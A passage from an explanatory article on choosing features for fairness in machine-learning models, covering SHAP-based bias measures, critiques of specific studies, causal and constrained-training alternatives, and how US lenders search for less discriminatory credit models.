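Despite these results, Openja and colleagues conclude that removing features such as activities and sex can make a model fairer with little or no loss of performance. They rely partly on a combined score, which adds up four performance measures (accuracy, precision, recall and F1, an average of precision and recall) and subtracts five error and fairness measures. But the performance measures are percentages and the others are mostly fractions. For the full student model, with students grouped by age, the score is

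$$233.12-1.70=231.42.$$

Reducing all five subtracted measures to zero would add only 1.7 points. Raising each of the four performance measures by less than half a percentage point would have the same effect.

One of the subtracted measures, the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions, also has the wrong sign for most models. A ratio of 1 means equality, and the further it falls below 1, the larger the disparity, so subtracting it rewards a model for a larger disparity in that range.

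The COMPAS results show how misleading the score can be. With defendants grouped by race, it ranks the model without age first:

| Measure | All features | Without age |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.4% | 57.5% |
| Recall | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Racial parity gap | 26 points | 42 points |
| Racial gap in false positive rates | 28 points | 48 points |
| Combined score | 256.59 | 257.45 |

Removing age made the model less accurate and greatly widened both racial gaps, but the increase in recall outweighed everything else. Openja and colleagues write that the fairness measures improved for race, but their own figures contradict this.

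They also combined feature removal with existing methods for reducing bias and found many significant improvements. One method, Fair-SMOTE, adds synthetic cases to balance the groups. On the student data, it improved 58 of 207 measurements with all features kept and 67 of 198 with mother's education removed. But these comparisons are between models with and without Fair-SMOTE on the same features, so they mostly show the effect of Fair-SMOTE rather than of removing the feature.

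### What the student data do show

The removal results for the student data include the demographic parity gap between protected groups, so we can use them to answer the original question without the bias ranks. This table shows the results when Openja and colleagues removed each of four features.

| Feature removed | SHAP rank | Accuracy | Parity gap between the sexes | Parity gap between age groups |
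|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.4% | 12.7 points | 29.9 points |
| Mother's education | 1 | 65.6% | 13.5 points | 27.1 points |
| Absences | 2 | 68.1% | 13.1 points | 25.8 points |
| Health | 3 | 67.6% | 13.5 points | 28.9 points |
| Activities | 22 | 69.0% | 13.4 points | 29.5 points |

Removing any of the four features changed the gap between the sexes by less than a point, so all four are low-bias on this measure. Mother's education is clearly predictive, since the model lost almost 3 percentage points of accuracy without it. Activities are not predictive, since the model did slightly better without them. Absences had the second-highest aggregate SHAP, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

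The answer depends on the protected attribute, because a feature can be low-bias for one attribute but not for another. Removing absences narrowed the gap between age groups by about 4 points, so a school concerned about age bias would not call absences a low-bias feature. These figures are averages over ten test samples, and differences of a point or less may be noise.

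## How should importance and fairness be combined when choosing features?

One obvious rule, removing features that are both biased and unimportant, can create a gap between groups where there was none. Suppose that ability has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in each of two equally large groups. A test measures ability exactly, except that everyone in one group scores 10 points too low. A model that takes the test score and adds 10 points for that group predicts everyone's ability perfectly, so its average prediction is 100 in both groups.

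Group membership moves each prediction 5 points up or down from the average, so its aggregate SHAP value is 5, compared with about 12.6 for the test. It is the less important feature, and a reviewer is more likely to call it biased because it is a protected attribute. If an analyst deletes it and refits the model, the best linear formula becomes 14.5 plus 0.9 times the test score. The average prediction is then 95.5 in the group that scores too low on the test and 104.5 in the other, a gap of 9 points. A school that admits everyone with a predicted ability above 100 would take half of each group under the old model, but 37 percent of the first group and 63 percent of the second under the new one.

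The same rule works well if the test is fair but the model learns from supervisors' ratings that are 10 points too low for one group. The model then subtracts 10 points for that group, and deleting group membership closes a 10-point gap. The aggregate SHAP value of group membership is again 5, so the analyst can't tell from this score whether removing the feature would widen or narrow the gap.

### Cut-offs on two rankings

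The simplest methods rank the features separately by importance and by bias, and set a cut-off on each ranking. The analyst then removes the features that rank high for bias and low for importance. Openja and colleagues took this approach, and none of their removals made a model significantly fairer.

The fairness scores of Little and colleagues are more useful for this purpose because they can be positive or negative. In the ability example, group membership would get a positive score, since the gap is larger without it, and the analyst would keep it. But leave-one-out retraining can give a score of zero to each of two features that can replace each other, as with the two identical income columns. Little and colleagues suggest permuting correlated features together, and they leave measuring the joint bias contribution of several features to future work.

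### Dividing the gap among the features

Shapley's formula can also divide up the gap itself. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, treat a model's unfairness as the payoff and the features as the players. For demographic parity, their definition reduces to the difference between the groups in a feature's average SHAP value:

$$\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)\mid A=1],$$

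where $A$ is the protected attribute. An analyst who already has the SHAP values only needs to average them by group. The contributions of all the features add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions, which can differ from the gap in approval rates at a particular cut-off.

The table applies this to the ability example. Contributions that favour the group the test marks correctly are positive, and the last column gives the root mean squared error.

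| Feature | Aggregate SHAP | Contribution to the gap | Gap after removing it and refitting | Error after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 12.6 | +10 | 0 | 15 |
| Group membership | 5 | −10 | 9 | 4.7 |

The contributions show that group membership offsets the bias in the test, but not what to remove. Deleting the test, the source of the bias, leaves a model that predicts 100 for everyone, which has no gap but is useless.

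Cesaro and Cozman (2019), in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, had earlier used the same difference, with the opposite sign, for the protected attribute alone. They trained three types of model on four datasets, with and without reweighting the training cases to reduce bias. The difference in SHAP values followed the gap in true positive rates more closely than it followed the ratio of favourable predictions. But in the ability example, the protected attribute's difference is 10 points even though the predictions have no gap, so an auditor needs the contributions of all the features.

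Begley and colleagues applied their method to the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. Marital status contributed most to accuracy but also contributed heavily to the gap. When they retrained the model with a penalty that eliminated its direct use of sex, the contribution of sex fell to zero, but those of marital status and relationship rose. The gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points, and more than 98 percent of the predictions stayed the same. When they instead trained a correction to close the gap, the corrected model used sex and relationship to offset marital status, much as the ability model uses group membership to offset the test.

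Comparing the groups' averages can miss other differences between them. In the earlier example, one group's scores are −1 and 1 and the other's are −2 and 2, so both averages are 0. The Wasserstein distance between them is 1. This is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match the other's distribution. *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses this distance and splits each feature's contribution into a positive part, which favours the unprotected group, and a negative part, which favours the protected one. A feature can have large contributions of both kinds if it helps a group in one range of scores and hurts it in another.

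Their method then changes the model without retraining it:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the distance.
2. Compress or stretch the values of those features before they enter the model.
3. Recalibrate the output so that it fits the outcomes or the original predictions again.
4. Search for the transformations that give the best combinations of bias and performance.

On synthetic data, this approach worked better than searching over the training algorithm's settings. But it needs several features to rebalance, because if the ability model had only the test score, recalibrating to the outcomes would undo any compression and restore the 9-point gap.

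### Using SHAP to propose feature sets

Training a model on every possible set of features takes too much computation when there are hundreds of features. In *REFRESH*, Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023) use SHAP to decide which sets are worth training a model on. They start from a model whose features an analyst chose for accuracy, and look for changes to the feature set that would improve a second property, such as fairness.

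REFRESH first groups correlated features and trains one model on all the features. For each group, it adds up the SHAP values of the group's features for each applicant and subtracts the sum from that applicant's prediction. The result approximates what a model without the group would predict, and the analyst can use it to estimate the fairness measure. REFRESH then drops features from the groups whose removal looks most helpful and adds unused features from the groups whose removal looks most harmful. Finally, it trains models on the new sets and measures their actual accuracy and fairness.

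If fairness is measured by the gap in average predictions, subtracting a feature group's SHAP values removes exactly its contribution to the gap as Begley and colleagues define it, so the two methods rank the feature groups in the same way. In the ability example, the approximation gives a gap of 10 points when group membership is removed, close to the 9 points that refitting gives.

Grouping matters because correlated features can replace one another. Sharma and colleagues compared predicted AUCs with the actual AUCs of retrained models, using data on 307,511 loans from the lender Home Credit. The predictions were reasonably accurate when they removed whole groups of features. When they removed one feature from a group, the predicted AUC was always too low, because the retrained model could use another feature from the same group. A correlation threshold of about 0.7 worked best for forming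 groups, since a very low threshold made the approximation much worse and a very high one created more groups to evaluate.

The original model used 184 of the 466 features, and REFRESH trained 121 alternatives. One improved both fairness and AUC, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that both gains might look marginal. Their tables show a much larger change in fairness, with the fairest model going from a parity difference of −0.269 and an AUC of 0.796 with at most 5 removals to −0.027 and 0.788 with up to 50. The two parity differences are so close to a factor of ten apart that a misplaced decimal point seems more likely than a real reduction of that size. The experiment is better evidence that SHAP can produce a useful shortlist than of how much fairness a lender can gain from it.

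### Searching for accuracy and fairness together

A multi-objective search measures accuracy and fairness separately instead of combining them in one score. It trains many candidate models and discards any model if another is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, along which higher accuracy always comes with less fairness. This avoids the problem with Openja and colleagues' combined score, in which fairness had little effect.

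Someone still has to choose a model from the frontier, and two models with similar accuracy and fairness may use very different features. In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025) therefore use feature importance to compare models after the search. They train models with different penalties for unfairness and measure each feature's importance in each model, using SHAP or permutation. An algorithm then groups models with similar feature importances, giving more weight to the features that distinguish models with different accuracy and fairness. A bank could then reject a group of models that relies on marital status, even if those models lie on the frontier.

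### Causal paths and human judgements

Causal methods choose features according to how the protected attribute affects them. Suppose ethnicity affects both education and district, and a lender accepts ethnicity influencing decisions through education but not through district. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) calls features like education admissible. Its algorithm, SeqSel, starts with a set of admissible features and searches for others that an analyst can add without letting the protected attribute influence decisions in an unacceptable way. The analyst doesn't need to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which.

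A later algorithm, FairCFS, starts with the features that are directly useful for predicting the outcome, and uses the features most closely connected to the protected attribute to block paths to that attribute. In *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023), FairCFS was fairer than eight other selection algorithms on seven real datasets and about as accurate.

The effect of removing a feature on fairness can depend on the causal graph. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) inferred a graph from the Adult data, but the data couldn't determine the direction of some arrows, such as the one between gender and occupation. They generated new data from two versions of the graph and trained models without various features. Under one version, some removals widened the gap in true positive rates by as much as 15 percentage points, while others narrowed it by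 as much as 13. Under the other, every removal narrowed the gap. The two graphs imply the same statistical independences, so some of this difference may come from the simple models that generated the data. Even so, a removal that helps on one dataset may not help on a very similar one.

People can also judge directly which features are acceptable. Little and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues for selecting features so that both the decision process and the outcomes are fair. In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 people who work on or regulate fair lending in the United States described how lenders do this today. Reviewers typically ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it is a close proxy for a protected attribute. According to a former regulator, many institutions keep colour-coded lists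 in which green features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones may not enter a model.

REFRESH also lets people overrule its suggestions. For example, an analyst may keep the address in a model of house prices, although it could be a proxy for race. Such judgements can prevent absurd selections, but rating each feature separately can't show how features offset one another. In the ability example, group membership would be on the red list and the test probably on the green one, which would leave the school with the 9-point gap.

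### Removing a feature or constraining the model

The main alternative to removal is constrained training, which keeps the features and penalizes or limits the gap while the model learns. Begley and colleagues' results on the Adult data allow a rough comparison. Eliminating the direct use of sex reduced the parity gap by less than a point. With one method of constrained training, reducing the gap from 10 points to 1 lowered accuracy from 84.7 percent to 83.3 percent.

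A small overall loss in performance can hide a larger loss for some people. In *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion*, Lucas, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which patients would leave addiction treatment early, then adjusted it to reduce the equalized odds gap between white patients and other patients.

| Measure | Before | After |
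|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap (average of the two rates) | 7.3 points | 3.0 points |
| AUC | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Early leavers the model identifies | 79.5% | 80.4% |
| Completers the model classifies correctly | 80.5% | 75.3% |

The AUC hardly changed, but the model now wrongly flags about five more of every 100 patients who would complete treatment. These errors do less harm if the clinic uses the predictions to offer extra support than if it uses them to withhold places in a programme.

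Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't consistently favour either approach. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), leaving out protected attributes worked better than explicit fairness constraints. But the data were synthetic, and the paper warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests also removing features that correlate highly with the protected attribute, but notes that group membership can carry valuable information.

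Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* for starting with all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, because excluding variables in advance can hide patterns in minority groups and make fairness harder to assess. Their case is mainly theoretical. It is strongest for the data used to test a model, since analysts can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. Whether the deployed model should also use the sensitive variables is a separate question.

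Constraints aren't always reliable either. Monjezi and colleagues tested two methods that adjust a trained model's outputs to equalize error rates, and in most cases their benefits did not persist when the data changed slightly.

In the ability example, how much a fairness constraint increases error depends on whether the model may use group membership. If it may, it can close the gap without any error. If it may use only the test score, the gap is 10 times the weight on the test. Halving the gap from 9 to 4.5 points then raises the typical error from 4.7 to 8.6, and closing it completely requires ignoring the test. Some training methods need the protected attribute during training but not when the model makes predictions. These methods treat people with identical inputs the same, but they can't make corrections that require the model to know a person's group.

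### Less discriminatory models in lending

US lenders have a legal reason to compare alternatives, because under disparate-impact law a policy can be unlawful if another would meet the same business needs with a smaller disparity. Lenders therefore look for what lawyers and researchers call a less discriminatory algorithm.

According to interviews by Black and colleagues, most lenders mainly use drop-one analysis, which retrains the model with one feature left out at a time and measures its fairness. Many interviewees considered this outdated, and one engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. A few firms instead train thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Black and colleagues did not interview smaller institutions or state regulators, and they recorded what practitioners believe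 works without testing whether it does.

Firms also differ in how much performance they will give up. Some allow no loss. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative because it scored 0.49 and the original scored 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Yet some firms let the same measures fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain an ageing model.

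Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models, because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. The builders may learn only that they must change a model, not which groups it disadvantages or why. Black and colleagues disagree that protected data can play no part in model development. As a compromise, some firms vary the features and settings and use protected data only to choose among the finished models.

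A search like this could go on forever, so Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, developed a rule for when to stop. The lender fixes a randomized training procedure and decides what a reduction in disparity is worth. It keeps training models until the expected benefit of one more is less than its cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reduction in disparity from one more model}]\le\frac{\text{cost of training a model}}{\text{value of one unit of reduction}}.$$

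The lender doesn't know the left-hand side, but the method gives an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases, fewer than ten models were enough.

Choosing the model with the best of many test results also makes that model look fairer than it is. Suppose that 60 models all have a true parity gap of 10 points, and that the errors in their measured gaps are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The smallest measured gap would average about 6.5 points. Hays and colleagues therefore distinguish between the measured disparity and the true one. A lender can check its chosen model on applicants whose data were not used in the search.

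The stopping rule covers only the training procedure the lender fixed. If all 60 models use the same features, the result doesn't show whether a different set would be fairer. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) widens the search by comparing different types of model as well as variants of one type, using mortgage lending as its example. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) argues that no purely quantitative definition is enough and that courts need a standard of reasonableness.

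Interviewees told Black and colleagues that regular examinations by regulators, more than lawsuits, made firms do this work. Firms may therefore do less of it after the federal withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement in 2026, although some states are moving toward more enforcement. California's legislature passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

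### A procedure for choosing features

The evidence supports using SHAP to suggest which features to test, and retraining the model to decide which to keep. The steps below combine findings from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

1. Choose the fairness measure, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before seeing any results, since an analyst who chooses afterwards can justify almost any selection.

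2. Group the correlated features. A correlation of 0.7 is a reasonable starting point, but the analyst should also put features together if they obviously record the same thing, such as monthly balances or the one-hot columns for postcode.

3. Add up the SHAP values within each group for each person. From these sums, calculate the group's aggregate SHAP value and its contribution to the gap. Groups that contribute much to the gap and little to the predictions are the first candidates for removal. Groups that reduce the gap are candidates to keep, even if their aggregate SHAP is low.

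4. Retrain without each candidate group, using several random seeds, and then without promising combinations. Also train constrained models on the full set of features, since removal may not be the best way to reduce the gap.

5. Test the finalists on people whose data played no part in training or selection. Report accuracy, error rates and every fairness gap for each group, with confidence intervals and the variation between seeds.

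6. Discard an option only if another is clearly better on accuracy or fairness and no worse on the other.

The intervals for fairness gaps are often wide. Suppose a lender tests a model on 10,000 applicants, including 1,000 from a minority, and the model approves about half of each group. The 90 percent interval for the parity gap is then about ±2.7 percentage points, before allowing for differences between seeds. The equalized odds gap is even less certain, because each of its rates uses only the good borrowers or only the bad ones.

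These invented results show how the last step works:

| Option | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 82.0% | 14 points |
| Without the balance columns | 81.2% | 15 points |
| Without district and related features | 81.5% | 9 points |
| All features, constrained training | 81.6% | 6 points |
| Without district and related features, constrained training | 80.7% | 4 points |

Removing the balance columns makes the model less accurate and less fair, so the lender can discard that option if the differences are larger than the noise. Constrained training on all features appears to beat removing district on both measures, but only by 0.1 points of accuracy and 3 points of parity. The lender should compare the two models' decisions on the same applicants, which gives a more precise estimate than comparing separate intervals. If the interval for the difference in the parity gap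 still includes zero, the lender should keep both options. The other three are on the frontier, and the lender can't determine from the data which of them is best.

### The choices that remain

Choosing from the frontier means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Black and colleagues found that in many firms, the staff responsible for model performance and those responsible for fair lending negotiate this case by case, and the business side makes the final decision. Lower accuracy may reduce the lender's profits, cause applicants to be wrongly rejected, or leave borrowers with loans they can't repay, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors.

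In the ability example, adding 10 points for one group makes every prediction correct, but people from different groups with the same test score then get different predictions. Whether this correction seems fair depends on whether one thinks equal scores or equal ability should lead to equal treatment. The example also assumes that the training data record true ability. In practice, an analyst may not know whether the test or the outcome is biased, and whether the model should use group membership depends on which it is.

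A lender also has to decide which group's disparity to reduce. One engineer told Black and colleagues that fair-lending work involves a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and that it is hard to reduce the disparities for all of them at once. Removing a feature may help one group and hurt another, and no fairness measure determines which group should come first.
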